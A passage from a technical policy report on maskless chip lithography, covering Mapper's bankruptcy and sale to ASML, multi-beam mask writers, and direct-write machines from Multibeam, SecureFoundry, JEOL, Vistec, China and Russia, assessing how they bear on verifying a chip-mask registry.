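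Wenxuecity gives a much fuller account of the plan, but it cites hardly any sources, so the details are less certain than the outline. In its version, the Pentagon wanted small numbers of advanced chips made in the United States, and would help only if Rusnano gave up control. The Pentagon approached SecureFoundry, a small American company whose founder, Lex Keen, had been a technical director at US Cyber Command. The government would order two machines for $20 million on behalf of the National Security Agency, and SecureFoundry would get the right to supply Mapper's machines to American agencies. Keen persuaded Rusnano to put its stake in a trust. In early December 2018 he told Mapper's staff in Delft that the deal was done.

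Then the Pentagon stopped answering. Wenxuecity reports that the official in charge had left and his successor had moved the $20 million to a programme for making defence chips at Intel. Another attempt to find the money ran into the federal government shutdown that began on 22 December. Mapper, which had about 270 employees, had already applied for protection from its creditors, and it went bankrupt on 28 December.

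Accounts differ on the Dutch government's part in this. Wenxuecity says that a Dutch envoy in Washington had signed a statement that the economics ministry would not immediately call in its €32 million of loans. Computable, writing three days after the bankruptcy, reported that the state had demanded repayment and that this finally pushed Mapper into bankruptcy. Both could be true if the ministry's promise depended on the American money.

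### The sale to ASML

The bankruptcy put Mapper's patents up for sale, and the Pentagon now worried about who would buy them. Mapper had approached investors in China, and a Russian fund was one of its main shareholders. According to van Gerven, the Pentagon urged the Dutch government to intervene, and Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, turned to ASML. Marc Hijink, an NRC journalist who wrote a book about ASML, told Computable the same story and called the Pentagon's pressure the biggest revelation in the book. Wenxuecity also claims, with less support, that the American ambassador told the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to keep the technology in the Netherlands and destroy it if necessary.

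Keijzer had to ask because the government had no power to stop a foreign sale. A law granting that power was still in preparation, according to Wenxuecity. ASML outbid its competitors, including SecureFoundry with a group of Dutch investors. Wenxuecity gives the winning bid as €75 million, up from a first offer of €35 million. ASML (2019) announced the purchase on 28 January without disclosing the price, and said it intended to hire most of Mapper's employees.

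ASML did not want to make electron-beam writers. It said in a statement that Mapper used electron beams differently from ASML, which uses them to inspect chips for defects. ASML's *Marco Wieland*, a profile of Mapper's co-founder, describes his work at ASML on multi-beam inspection machines. According to Wenxuecity, the American defence and energy departments asked ASML to continue with the writing machine, but ASML declined.

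### Two explanations of the failure

Van Gerven reports that ASML had considered electron beams as a successor to its optical scanners but concluded around 2000 that they would never be fast enough. Mapper's results support that conclusion for volume production. After 18 years, its machine wrote less than one wafer an hour, against a target of ten. Approaching the speed of a scanner would still have required a cluster of ten faster machines.

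Mapper never ran the full array, so its results don't rule out ten wafers an hour. Its engineers expected the electron source already in the FLX-1200 to support that speed after upgrades to the optics. But a full array would have had ten times as many groups of beams to match, and differences between groups were already the main cause of uneven lines.

Towards the end, once EUV scanners began to work, Mapper stopped presenting its machine as a rival to them and marketed it for making chips that are each slightly different, which it also demonstrated with CEA-Leti. Scanners are badly suited to this because a mask prints the same pattern every time. A security agency that wants a few thousand unique chips can tolerate an hour per layer. The Pentagon's interest suggests that the demand was real.

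Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, thought the market for Mapper's machines was too small. He told Bits&Chips in 2019 that it was mainly the US military and came to "one tool a year at most". At $10 million a machine, that would have brought in about $37,000 a year for each of Mapper's 270 employees, before the cost of parts, which was too little to sustain a company of that size.

Both explanations are about whether Mapper could make money. A government that wanted chips without registered masks would not need a market and could pay for slow machines, as the Pentagon nearly did. Mapper's €200 million would buy about five or six mask sets for a 3 nm chip, on the estimate given earlier. Such a government would find it harder to reduce the overlay error, which would have to be several times smaller before the machine could write the critical layers of an advanced chip.

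### What became of the technology

Some of Mapper's technology remained in Russia after ASML's purchase. As a condition of Rusnano's investment, Mapper had built a factory in Moscow to make the small silicon lenses that focus the beams. Rusnano took over the factory after the bankruptcy, according to Wenxuecity, and it now belongs to a Russian maker of military drones. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the factory still produces chips, using ASML lithography equipment. So Russia has a plant that once made a key component of Mapper's machine, regardless of who owns the patents, but it is far from having the whole machine because the blanker, the data system and the stage all came from elsewhere.

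Computable reported that an auctioneer in Delft sold leftover parts and clean-room equipment, including a stainless-steel vacuum tank and test rigs for clamping wafers. According to Wenxuecity, SecureFoundry planned to ship the last complete machine to the United States in 2021. The company has since introduced a writer with 65,000 beams. *SecureFoundry aims to redefine chipmaking with Hyper-Beam Array (HBA) Lithography System*, in Silicon Semiconductor, describes it as based on an architecture from Europe. The article does not mention Mapper, but Mapper's machine had the same number of beams. Keen says the new writer patterned a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes. At that rate, a 300 mm wafer, which has nine times the area, would take about two and a quarter hours, which is slower than the FLX-1200 in 2017.

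People also carried knowledge out of Mapper. In August 2024 Dutch police arrested a Russian engineer who had joined the company in 2015, moved to ASML after the sale and later worked at the Dutch chipmaker NXP. He had operated the machines that made Mapper's electron lenses. According to early reports, he had taken documents from both Mapper and ASML.

In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced him to three years in prison for breaking sanctions against Russia. He had shared files about making microchips with a person in Russia through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), a law firm's summary of the judgment. The court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks and, as Newsday reported, of taking payment.

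The case offers little evidence on whether Mapper's designs reached Russia. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a legal guide, says the conviction was for information from ASML and NXP, and does not mention Mapper. NRC's article on the trial, which a user posted in English on the SemiWiki forum, reports that investigators found 105 ASML documents on his devices. Some were confidential presentations, but none was a blueprint for a lithography machine. Specialists who spoke to NRC called the information fairly generic. His former wife said that he had discussed building a 28 nm fab with Russian scientists. The attempted purchase described by NRC was of a second-hand deposition furnace, which such a fab would need with or without photomasks.

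## Multi-beam mask writers and the alternative of secret masks

While Mapper was trying to write wafers with thousands of electron beams, its Viennese rival IMS Nanofabrication turned a similar idea into a machine for writing photomasks. Chipmakers now rely on that machine for their most advanced masks. A government that wanted to avoid a mask registry could try to convert one of these machines to write wafers, or could use it to write masks that it never registers. Using secret masks is much faster for making more than a handful of chips, but it also requires a scanner that inspectors aren't watching.

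### How the machines write a mask

For decades mask makers drew their patterns with a single electron beam. The machine shapes the beam into a small rectangle and builds up the pattern one rectangle at a time, so the writing time depends on how many rectangles the pattern needs. That number has grown greatly, because designers now distort the shapes on a mask to compensate for blurring in the scanner, and curved shapes break up into many tiny rectangles. NuFlare, the Japanese company that leads in single-beam writers, raised the current density of its beam from 70 to 1,200 amperes per square centimetre in a little over a decade to keep writing times steady, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins*. It could not raise the density further. Klein and Platzgummer (2016), in *MBMW-101*, put the writing time for the most complex masks at well over 30 hours, when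 the industry wanted less than 24.

IMS's machine has one electron source, and lenses widen its beam to about 25 mm. The beam hits a plate with 512 rows of 512 holes, which split it into 262,144 beams, each with its own switch as in Mapper's machine. More lenses then accelerate the electrons from 5 to 50 kiloelectronvolts and shrink the array 200 times, to a square 82 micrometres wide of beams 20 nm across. The mask moves steadily underneath while the beams switch on and off.

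Platzgummer and colleagues explain that up to 16 beams contribute to each spot, so the machine can tolerate about 100 dead ones. Mapper's design did much less averaging across beams, so differences between its groups of beams made its lines uneven.

Because the array sweeps over the whole pattern, a complicated mask takes no longer than a simple one. IMS's first production model, the MBMW-101 of 2016, delivers at most 1 µA and writes an area of 100 by 130 mm in under 10 hours. At a dose of 100 µC/cm², the exposure itself would take only 3.6 hours. The rest of the time is presumably overhead, such as reversing the stage between stripes and recalibrating the beams.

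An advanced mask still takes about ten hours to write. The latest IMS model has 590,000 beams, and Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026) say in *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* that it writes EUV masks for 2 nm chips more than ten times as fast as a single-beam machine. NuFlare now sells multi-beam writers too. Its MBM-2000PLUS delivers 2.1 µA and takes 8.7 hours at a dose of 150 µC/cm², and the newer MBM-3000 takes 10.5 hours at 200 µC/cm². Writing times have barely fallen in a decade because finer masks need higher doses, which offset the increase in beam current.

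### Who has them

IMS and NuFlare are the only companies selling multi-beam mask writers for leading-edge chips. MarketPublishers' *Global Multi-beam Mask Writer Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2023-2029* gives IMS more than 75 per cent of the market, but this is a consultancy's sales page and does not show the basis for the figure. IMS belongs largely to its own customers. In 2023 Intel, the majority owner, agreed to sell about 10 per cent to TSMC at a valuation of $4.3 billion, after selling nearly 20 per cent to the investment firm Bain Capital. Trojer and Platzgummer also list Samsung, SK hynix and Micron among the chipmakers that depend on the machines.

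There seems to be no public count of the multi-beam mask writers in use, but demand allows a rough estimate. A machine that spends 10 hours on each mask and runs 80 per cent of the time makes about 700 masks a year. The roughly 20,000 masks for designs below 8 nm in 2018 would therefore have needed about 30 machines. Chipmakers have more advanced designs now, but simpler machines can write many of the masks in each set. The total is probably between a few dozen and about a hundred.

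The number of multi-beam writers should grow, though perhaps not quickly. In a 2025 survey by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, 88 per cent of respondents expected purchases of these machines to rise over the next three years. But Quartr's *JEOL (6951) Q4 2026 earnings summary* describes a slow recovery in this market for JEOL, the Japanese company that builds part of IMS's machine.

Single-beam writers are more common than multi-beam writers and can make many of the masks for optical scanners. In the year to June 2019, eleven mask makers wrote about 180,000 masks on them, averaging 8.6 hours each, which implies more than 200 machines. Demand for single-beam writers was still strong in 2025, especially in China, according to Quartr's *JEOL (6951) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. A government could therefore write secret masks for many older chips without a multi-beam machine.

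### Converting a mask writer to write wafers

In a multi-beam mask writer, IMS supplies the electron optics and JEOL builds the stage and the equipment that loads the masks, according to AEI's *Multi-Beam Mask Writer Cuts Tact Time of IC Process*. Converting the machine to write on wafers would leave most of the optics unchanged but replace most of JEOL's equipment.

The mask writer's stage holds a square plate of quartz 152 mm wide and 6 mm thick. A 300 mm wafer is twice as wide and less than 1 mm thick, so writing on one requires a stage with longer travel, a larger vacuum chamber, a chuck that pulls the wafer flat, and a different loading robot. All of this technology already exists, since JEOL itself makes electron-beam machines that write on wafers.

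Alignment is harder. A mask usually starts out blank, so the writer only has to place the pattern accurately on its own grid. NuFlare's MBM-2000PLUS does this to within 1.3 nm across the whole mask. A wafer already carries earlier layers, and etching and heating have slightly stretched and warped it. The machine would have to find marks in those layers, measure the distortion and bend the new pattern to match. Mask writers do a simple version of this for the few kinds of mask that need two patterned layers. Their accuracy on blank plates suggests that a converted machine might achieve better overlay than Mapper's 25 nm, but nobody appears to have published a test.

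Heating would be a problem mostly because the job takes so long. A current of 1 µA at 50 kV delivers only a twentieth of a watt. But silicon expands about five times as much as quartz per degree, and warming a 300 mm wafer by a hundredth of a degree lengthens it by about 8 nm. The machine would have to hold the temperature steadier than that for 20 hours, or stop often to find the alignment marks again. A machine with enough columns to deliver 200 µA would finish sooner but would put 10 watts into the wafer.

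The beams may also be too coarse. A scanner shrinks the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size, so a line 15 nm wide on the wafer is 60 nm wide on the mask. Klein and Platzgummer showed the MBMW-101 writing lines at a half-pitch of 30 nm, which would be enough for a 28 nm chip but is twice the half-pitch of the finest wiring at 5 nm. Platzgummer and colleagues expected beams 10 nm wide to reach a half-pitch of 12 nm. But each of those beams has a quarter of the area, so at the same current density the machine would deliver a quarter of the current. One layer would take more than three days instead of 20 hours.

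IMS Nanofabrication knows these difficulties because it began with wafers. It lists a project on multi-beam direct writing that ran from 2002 to 2006. *Projection maskless lithography*, by Brandstätter, Loeschner and colleagues (2004), gives the design's target as 2 to 5 wafers an hour for small and medium production runs at the 45 nm node. The hardware never came close to that. In 2010, *50 keV electron-beam projection maskless lithography (PML2)*, by Klein, Klikovits and colleagues, reported first results from a test bench with about 2,500 beams.

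By then IMS was already moving to masks. Intel had invested in 2009, and IMS began developing a mask writer soon afterwards. It made the change because a wafer writer that could compete with scanners needed about 2,000 times the current of a useful mask writer. IMS exposed silicon wafers with its prototype mask writer only to test the optics, and it used only 150 mm wafers, which are almost exactly as wide as a mask. KLA-Tencor, an American maker of inspection equipment, had a more ambitious plan for 36 columns writing six wafers at once, but by 2013 it had not yet proven a single column.

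Even a perfect conversion would produce very few wafers. If a government obtained and converted 50 mask writers, perhaps half of all those in the world, they would write 60 wafer-layers a day at 20 hours per wafer-layer. A 5 nm chip needs about 70 masks, so if the beams had to write a layer for each mask, the 50 machines would finish less than one wafer a day.

### Writing the mask once or every wafer

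The same machine is far more productive writing masks than writing wafers. The scanner shrinks the pattern by a factor of four in each direction, so the pattern on a mask covers 16 times the area of the field it prints. At the same dose and current, writing the mask therefore takes as long as writing 16 fields directly onto a wafer. A wafer holds about 80 fields by area, or about 91 counting those partly over the edge, as Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light* does. Writing one wafer takes about five times as long as writing the mask, and the mask can print thousands of wafers.

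The published times give a slightly different ratio. Writing a mask takes 10 hours and writing one layer of a wafer takes 20, so the mask is quicker once the fab prints more than half a wafer. But the 20-hour figure is for maximum current with no overhead, while the 10-hour figure comes from a working machine. At the MBMW-101's mask-writing rate of about 13 cm² an hour, a wafer would take 54 hours. With either figure, the secret mask is quicker even if the fab prints only one wafer.

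For a 5 nm chip, writing 70 masks would keep one machine busy for 29 days. Writing 70 layers directly onto a single wafer, at 20 hours per layer, would take 58 days. For 100 wafers, direct writing would take 16 years, while the masks would still take 29 days, plus a day or two of scanner time.

Even if blanks, chemical processing and inspection tripled the cost of each mask, the secret mask would still be cheaper than direct writing from the second wafer. Some layers need several masks on an optical scanner, but an electron beam can write them in one go. If a layer needed four masks, the government would spend 40 hours on masks and save 20 hours a wafer, so it would still save time overall from the third wafer. Direct writing on a mask writer is quicker only for about 16 fields or fewer. A large AI processor fills more than half a field, so each field holds only one, and 16 processors are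 enough to test a design but not to train a large model.

A machine built for wafers would do better. The table compares one 10-hour mask with several direct-write machines, assuming an immersion scanner takes 12 seconds to print each layer from the mask. The times for the FLX-1200 and the larger machines are those given earlier.

| Direct-write machine | Time per wafer-layer | Wafers at which a secret mask becomes quicker |
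|---|---|---|
| Converted mask writer, 1 µA | 20 hours | 1 |
| Mapper's FLX-1200 in 2017 | 85 minutes | 8 |
| Mapper's planned machine, 175 µA | 6.7 minutes | 92 |
| Cluster of machines, 2 mA | 35 seconds | about 1,550 |

Fabs usually move wafers in batches of 25, so using a mask becomes faster than direct writing within the first batch, even when the direct writer is the FLX-1200. Nobody has built the two faster machines in the table.

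### What a secret mask still needs

All this assumes that the government can make a usable mask and print from it without getting caught. It needs a blank, time on a mask writer, a way to find defects, and a scanner.

Blanks are the easiest of these to hide. An EUV blank is a very flat plate with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon that reflect the light. These blanks are hard to make, and most come from two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC. A treaty body could ask both for their sales records, but one design needs only about 70 plates and some spares, which a government could buy before the treaty took effect. Blanks for optical masks are simpler and come from more suppliers.

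Inspection matters because a scanner copies every defect on a mask into every field. If a large processor fills the field, one defect can ruin every chip the mask prints, whereas a random error in direct writing usually ruins only one. The mask writer may not cause many defects. Klein and Platzgummer report that two customers found none from the MBMW-101 on the masks they inspected. But dust, flaws in the blank and faulty etching can still spoil a mask. Respondents to the eBeam Initiative's survey ranked inspection and repair just behind mask writing as an investment priority. A government without a mask-inspection machine could print a test wafer instead and look for faults that recur in every field. This is slower and finds defects only after printing, but fabs ordinarily have the equipment.

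The main obstacle to using secret masks is the need for a scanner that inspectors don't know about. A government that has one has little reason to write wafers directly. At ASML's figure of 6,000 exposures a day, one hidden immersion scanner could print 70 layers on about 85 wafers a day, about 100 times the output of the 50 converted mask writers. A chip designed for EUV would also need an EUV scanner.

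In a declared fab, whether a secret mask would go undetected depends on what the reader at the mask loader checks. If it reads only a label, the government can copy a registered mask's label onto a secret mask and print forbidden chips in place of permitted ones. The number of exposures would still match the number of wafers, which it would not with direct writing. However, the secret masks would remain as physical evidence that a surprise inspection could find.

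Copying the label no longer works if inspectors measure the pattern on each mask and then keep the mask sealed or under watch until it enters the scanner. If they have also accounted for every scanner, there is none left in which to use a secret mask. Direct writing then becomes attractive although it is slow, since it needs neither a mask nor a scanner. But a government in that position would want a machine designed for wafers, because a converted mask writer would need nearly two months to write one wafer.

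## Maskless tools on sale or announced by 2026

A government can buy a machine designed to write wafers directly, but none on the market in 2026 could write the fine layers of an advanced AI processor at a useful speed. Single-beam writers can draw lines less than 10 nm wide, but they would take days or months to write each layer of a full wafer. The fastest electron-beam machine with a published speed comes from Multibeam, a Californian company, and typically writes one or two wafers an hour. Its densest patterns have lines 50 nm wide, slightly coarser than the finest wiring in a 28 nm chip.

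### Multibeam's separate columns

David Lam founded Multibeam in 2010 after acquiring a set of electron-beam technologies. He had founded Lam Research, now a major supplier of chipmaking equipment, in 1980, but no longer has any role there.

Mapper and IMS split the electrons from one source into thousands of beams. Multibeam instead places about 18 miniature columns side by side above the wafer. "Each column is only one beam," Lam told LaPedus. The columns write different parts of the wafer at the same time, and each calibrates and aligns itself. If they shared a 300 mm wafer equally, each would write about 39 cm².

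This design avoids some of Mapper's problems. Multibeam has to match only 18 beams, while Mapper had to match thousands. Beams in separate columns also hardly disturb each other on the way to the wafer. But with so few beams, each must carry far more current than one of Mapper's did.

LaPedus quotes a paper by Multibeam and the packaging company Deca that gives two more reasons for the machine's speed. The columns keep writing while the stage moves, which makes them about five times faster, according to the paper. They also use a low beam energy of 5 kV, which speeds up the exposure but is probably one reason Multibeam's lines are coarser than those of a 100 kV laboratory machine.

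### The first machine at SkyWater

Multibeam delivered its first production machine in 2024 to SkyWater, an American foundry whose fab in Minnesota uses 200 mm wafers. Such fabs have few ways to print very fine lines, because scanner makers build their most advanced models for 300 mm wafers. SkyWater (2024) said the new machine gave it the world's most advanced 200 mm lithography.

SkyWater planned to accept the first customer designs for the e-beam machine in the last quarter of 2024, for prototypes and quick production runs. According to *Skywater to install high volume e-beam machine* (2024), the planned products included readout chips for infrared and other image sensors. These chips can be too large for a scanner's field.

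LaPedus gives the machine's resolution as 80 nm, but according to the 2024 article, the machine can produce features below 50 nm. The figures may refer to different patterns, since an electron beam can usually draw an isolated line more finely than lines in a dense group.

In 2025 Multibeam raised $31 million to develop a version for 300 mm wafers and for the large square panels used in packaging. LaPedus reports in *Multibeam Obtains Funding For Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography* that the round was led by Onto Innovation, which makes measurement and inspection equipment, and the venture arm of Lam Research. The venture arms of the foundry UMC and the chip designer MediaTek also invested. Onto's chief executive, Michael Plisinski, said he saw "enormous potential" in packages whose wiring is finer than 1 µm. The sum is small compared with the €200 million that Mapper raised, but such wiring is also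 much easier to pattern than the transistors of an advanced chip.

### The MBX system

Multibeam launched its second-generation machine, the MBX, in July 2026. Multibeam's *Purpose-Built Patterning for the AI Era* specifies a minimum feature size of 30 nm for isolated features and 50 nm for dense ones. The machine accepts wafers up to 300 mm across and panels 310 mm wide.

Each writing chamber typically processes one or two wafers an hour. The page also lists a maximum of 25, but only for writing an identity code on each chip, which covers very little of the wafer. The page lists a limit of three chambers per machine in one place and two in another, so a full machine would write between two and six wafers an hour, compared with up to 295 for an immersion scanner.

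LaPedus gave the older machine's speed as 2 to 25 wafers an hour for each writing module. The higher figure was probably also for writing identity codes. The lower figure, if it was for 200 mm wafers, is consistent with the MBX's speed, because a 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area.

Mapper's FLX-1200 needed 65,000 beams to write about one wafer an hour, so a similar speed from Multibeam's 18 beams needs explaining. Multibeam doesn't publish its beam current. At Slot and colleagues' limit of about 0.2 µA per beam, 18 beams would deliver 3.6 µA, or about 13,000 µC in an hour. That is enough to expose 18 per cent of a 300 mm wafer at a dose of 100 µC/cm², or about 60 per cent at 30 µC/cm².

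One wafer an hour is therefore plausible if the pattern is sparse or the resist is sensitive, provided the beams skip blank areas. Coarse packaging wiring could go faster, because a wider beam can carry more current. A fine, dense layer would probably be slower. Exposing half the wafer at 100 µC/cm² would take about 2.7 hours.

The MBX's overlay error is typically below 30 per cent of the line width, or 15 nm for lines 50 nm wide. Mapper's design allowed an error of only 8 nm for 45 nm features. Making the critical layers of a 28 nm chip would therefore require slightly finer lines and better alignment than Multibeam promises.

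Multibeam's single-chamber machine takes up about 27 m², including space for servicing. The company says the machine needs no special control of the room's temperature, vibration or electromagnetic interference. It would fit in a modest building, but the wafers would still need a fab for the other steps.

### What Multibeam is selling it for

Multibeam's product page for the 300 mm MBX, *MBX-300*, lists advanced packaging, photonics (chips that carry signals as light) and quantum devices as the main uses. Multibeam doesn't market the MBX for leading-edge processors, and its president, Ken MacWilliams, told LaPedus that the company's markets don't need EUV.

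Direct writing is well suited to chip packaging. A large AI processor often combines several chips on a shared base called an interposer, which holds the wiring between them. In some packaging methods, the manufacturer embeds the chips in a moulded plastic wafer and then builds the wiring on top. The chips shift slightly during moulding, and a mask's fixed pattern can't be adjusted to fit their new positions. A direct-write machine can measure where each chip ended up and adjust the wiring to match. It can also write an interposer larger than a scanner's field without joining several exposures.

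National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan placed the order that Multibeam announced for the MBX, with shipment planned for 2027. Multibeam (2026) says the university will install the machine in a new building and use it for academic research and joint projects with Taiwanese chipmakers, including work on wiring between chips and large interposers. Burn Lin, a professor there who worked at TSMC from 2000 to 2015, praised its "fast throughput in comparison to single-beam systems", which are much slower than the scanners TSMC uses.

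Multibeam says its number of installed machines is growing, but SkyWater is the only earlier customer it names. The company also has sales partners in Taiwan and Japan. A government could probably order a machine, subject to export rules, but it wouldn't find many second-hand ones.

### How much faster than other machines?

Multibeam has claimed that its tools are 10, 100 and even 1,000 times as productive as other equipment, but it uses several baselines. In its current specifications, it says the MBX is well over 10 times as productive as a single-beam electron writer. It also says the MBX is more than 100 times faster than optical lithography, but this refers to the wait for the first pattern, which a scanner can't print until the masks are ready. Elsewhere on the same page, it claims 10 to 1,000 times the productivity of "conventional e-beam".

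In earlier publicity about electron beams, LaPedus reported in 2025 that Multibeam's throughput was more than 100 times that of conventional systems. MacWilliams gave about the same ratio compared with single-beam machines in the abstract of a talk for SEMI, a semiconductor industry association.

The two speedups claimed for electron beams, well over 10 times and nearly 100 times, could both be right for different comparisons. Eighteen columns can write up to 18 times as fast as one identical column. If writing without stopping the stage also makes each column five times faster, the combined speedup is 90 times, but only over a single-beam machine that stops at each small area before writing it. A laboratory machine with more current or a faster stage would reduce the advantage. Without a published test on the same pattern and resist, 10 times is the safer figure.

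The comparison with optical lithography is useful to a designer waiting for a prototype, but it is a poor guide to how many chips a fab can make. Writing 40 masks for a 28 nm chip, at 8.6 hours each, would keep one mask writer busy for about two weeks. In that time, one MBX chamber running at two wafers an hour could write nearly 700 wafer-layers. Once the masks were ready, an immersion scanner could print the same number in under two and a half hours.

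### SecureFoundry's machine

SecureFoundry, the American company that tried to rescue Mapper, has a machine called the Hyper-Beam Array with as many beams as Mapper's FLX-1200. SecureFoundry (2025) says it accepts wafers from 100 to 300 mm across and works best for nodes between 22 and 65 nm. Its only published speed is for a 100 mm wafer and is equivalent to about 0.4 wafers an hour at 300 mm.

Like the number of beams, two other details suggest that SecureFoundry's machine is closely related to Mapper's. It scans each wafer twice to fill in anything the first pass missed, as Mapper had planned to do. *Rapid Nanofabrication with Maskless Multi-Electron Beam Direct Write System*, a conference abstract by Emanuel, Choi and colleagues, describes SecureFoundry's technology, and its only reference is a paper about Mapper.

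If SecureFoundry's hardware is essentially the same as Mapper's, Mapper's test results are the best guide to what it can do. In Mapper's standard test, the overlay error was too large for a 28 nm chip's critical layers. SecureFoundry claims to reach 22 nm, but its announcement includes no line-width or overlay measurements to support this.

SecureFoundry sells manufacturing services, not machines, and runs the writer only in secure facilities in the United States. According to Dallas Innovates, the company first made chips for military and intelligence systems and later took on prototypes, short runs and replacements for obsolete parts. The American government therefore already has a supplier that uses this machine, but a foreign government couldn't simply buy one.

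The company also promises its defence customers a record of every chip from design to wafer. Such records might help a treaty inspector check what the machine had written, if the government let the inspector see them and the operator hadn't altered them.

### Conventional single-beam writers

Single-beam writers, which laboratories have used for decades, draw much finer lines than Multibeam's machines. The University of Southampton's *Electron beam lithography facility* has a JEOL JBX-8100FS that can write features smaller than 10 nm on wafers up to 200 mm across. Its beam current ranges from 0.1 to 200 nA.

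Such a machine is too slow for whole wafers, especially at fine resolution. At 200 nA and a dose of 100 µC/cm², exposing half of a 200 mm wafer would take about 22 hours. The narrowest lines need a narrower beam with less current, and at 1 nA the same job would take six months, not counting the time to move the stage and check the alignment. The university gives no wafers-per-hour figure, and a laboratory writing small test patterns has little use for one.

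Machines from the German company Vistec speed up writing by shaping the beam into rectangles of various sizes, as single-beam mask writers do. They can also expose a frequently repeated shape all at once by sending the beam through a small stencil. The stencil is a physical master, like a photomask, but it holds only a few reusable shapes, so an inspector who found it would learn little about the chip.

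Vistec's direct-write machines are already used in commercial manufacturing. Vistec (2026) reports a double-digit number of installations at foundries that make compound semiconductors, which are chips built on materials such as gallium nitride instead of silicon. It is also installing a 300 mm machine at the Taiwan Semiconductor Research Institute, after delivering a 200 mm one the year before. The University of Tokyo has a model that can write either wafers or masks. Vistec aims the machines at photonics, research and factories that make many products in small numbers, and its announcement gives no wafers-per-hour figure.

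### Machines developed in China and Russia

In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced Xizhi, which it calls China's first commercial electron-beam lithography machine. The university's researchers said export controls had kept leading Chinese institutions from buying similar equipment, according to eHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025). Even so, China's Tongji University lists a German machine, Raith's EBPG 5200, which writes lines less than 7.8 nm wide on wafers up to 200 mm across.

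Xizhi works at 100 kV and draws lines 8 nm wide with a precision of 0.6 nm. The announcements don't explain what the 0.6 nm measures, so it can't be compared with the overlay error of other machines, and they don't give a throughput in wafers per hour. They describe a single beam, and resists usually need a high dose at 100 kV, so a full wafer would probably take at least as long as on the JEOL machine at the same current.

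Xizhi's developers intend it for quantum chips and for the early stages of semiconductor research, when engineers often change a design. Chen (2025) reported in *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* that the price was below the international average and that possible buyers included HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company. Huawei designs AI processors, but a machine like this would be more useful for testing small structures than for producing processors. The machine was on the market while still in application testing, and no report gives the number sold.

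Russia's machine is much coarser. CNews' *В России создали суверенную установку электронно-лучевой литографии для выпуска чипов* (2026) reported in July that the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) had built prototypes of an electron-beam writer for 150 nm chips. CNews learned of the prototypes from a June tender for their transport. In April, www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026) had described the machine as still in development.

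Frontier India's *Russia Quietly Finishes Its First 150 nm Lithography Machine* reports two prototypes, which ZNTC expected to test for about four months. The tests were to include overlay, but no overlay results have been published. After testing, ZNTC planned to send the machines to an undisclosed site about 2,000 km away. Neither the tender nor the later reports give the machines' speed. They would probably make prototype chips and small batches for uses such as defence and spacecraft.

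The Russian machine can also write photomasks, which may matter more than writing wafers. ZNTC already sells an optical machine for 350 nm chips and plans to produce one for 130 nm chips from 2027. Because projection usually shrinks the pattern, a writer that can draw 150 nm lines is fine enough to make masks for both, if it places the lines accurately. The 350 nm machine prints 43 wafers of 200 mm diameter an hour, and its basic version costs just under 392 million roubles, according to www1.ru (2026). For anything beyond a small batch, Russia would get far more chips by using the electron beam to write masks for the optical machine than by writing wafers directly.

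### Writers that use light

Some maskless machines draw the pattern with light. In a common design, a laser shines on a chip covered with tiny mirrors, and a computer tilts each mirror to send its light either into a lens or away from it. The lens projects the image onto the resist, much as a digital projector does onto a screen. Thousands of mirrors can work at once, so the machine can cover a large area quickly.

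Light spreads out as it passes through the lens, which limits how fine the pattern can be. For evenly spaced lines, the smallest half-pitch is

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. In a single exposure, k can't be less than 0.25. Light with a wavelength of 405 nm and a lens with an NA of 1 would therefore give a half-pitch of about 100 nm at best. Immersion scanners obey the same rule, but their 193 nm light and lenses with an NA of 1.35 bring the limit down to about 36 nm.

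Packaging machines print features well above their resolution limit because they have to cover large surfaces quickly. The South Korean electronics company LG signed a contract in August 2026 to supply one to a packaging firm. Tom's Hardware's *LG enters chip packaging arena with Laser Direct Imaging machine* describes a system that uses 405 nm light and handles panels up to 600 mm square. Its sharpest version draws lines and gaps 1.5 µm wide, about 33 times as wide as the finest wiring in a 28 nm chip.

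Direct-imaging machines can print lines fine enough for some of the wiring in AI processor packages. In two versions of CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processors to memory, the wiring has lines and gaps at least 2 µm wide. KLA and Screen Holdings are among the established suppliers of these machines, and about a dozen other companies in Europe and Asia make them. Because so many firms use this equipment for lawful work, a registry that included packaging masks would have a large gap from the start, though the equipment would have almost no effect on a registry limited to masks for the chips themselves.

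Laboratory machines can print finer features. A team at Jinan University in China added a second light-controlling device that puts neighbouring pixels out of phase, so that their waves cancel in the gaps between lines, as they do with advanced photomasks. AZoNano's *Researchers Integrate Phase Shift Mask Principles Into Programmable Maskless Lithography* (2026) reports lines about 60 nm wide and a half-pitch of about 118 nm in a single exposure, using green light and a lens with an NA of 1.4. Two exposures reduced the half-pitch to 79 nm.

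With a scanner's light and lens, the method would in principle give a half-pitch of about 46 nm, close to that of the finest wiring in a 28 nm chip. But the experiment used a lens with 100-fold reduction, which covers only a tiny area at a time, and the report gives no writing speed. A production machine would also need a light-controlling device that survives deep-ultraviolet laser pulses and a way to send it huge amounts of pattern data, which is already a problem for electron-beam writers.

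### The machines compared

The resolutions in the table aren't strictly comparable, because makers of single-beam machines give the narrowest line their machines can draw, while SecureFoundry and ZNTC give the chip generation their machines are meant for. SecureFoundry's speed is an estimate scaled up from a 100 mm wafer.

| Maker and machine | Resolution | Largest wafer or panel | Wafers per hour | Known installations or orders | Intended use |
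|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multibeam, first generation | 80 nm | 200 mm | 2 per module; up to 25 for small codes | SkyWater, 2024 | Prototypes and quick production runs |
| Multibeam, MBX | 30 nm isolated, 50 nm dense | 300 mm wafer or 310 mm panel | 1–2 per chamber; up to 25 for small codes | National Tsing Hua University, due in 2027 | Packaging, photonics and quantum devices |
| SecureFoundry, Hyper-Beam Array | 22–65 nm nodes | 300 mm | About 0.4 | One announced, in the United States | Defence chips and other short runs |
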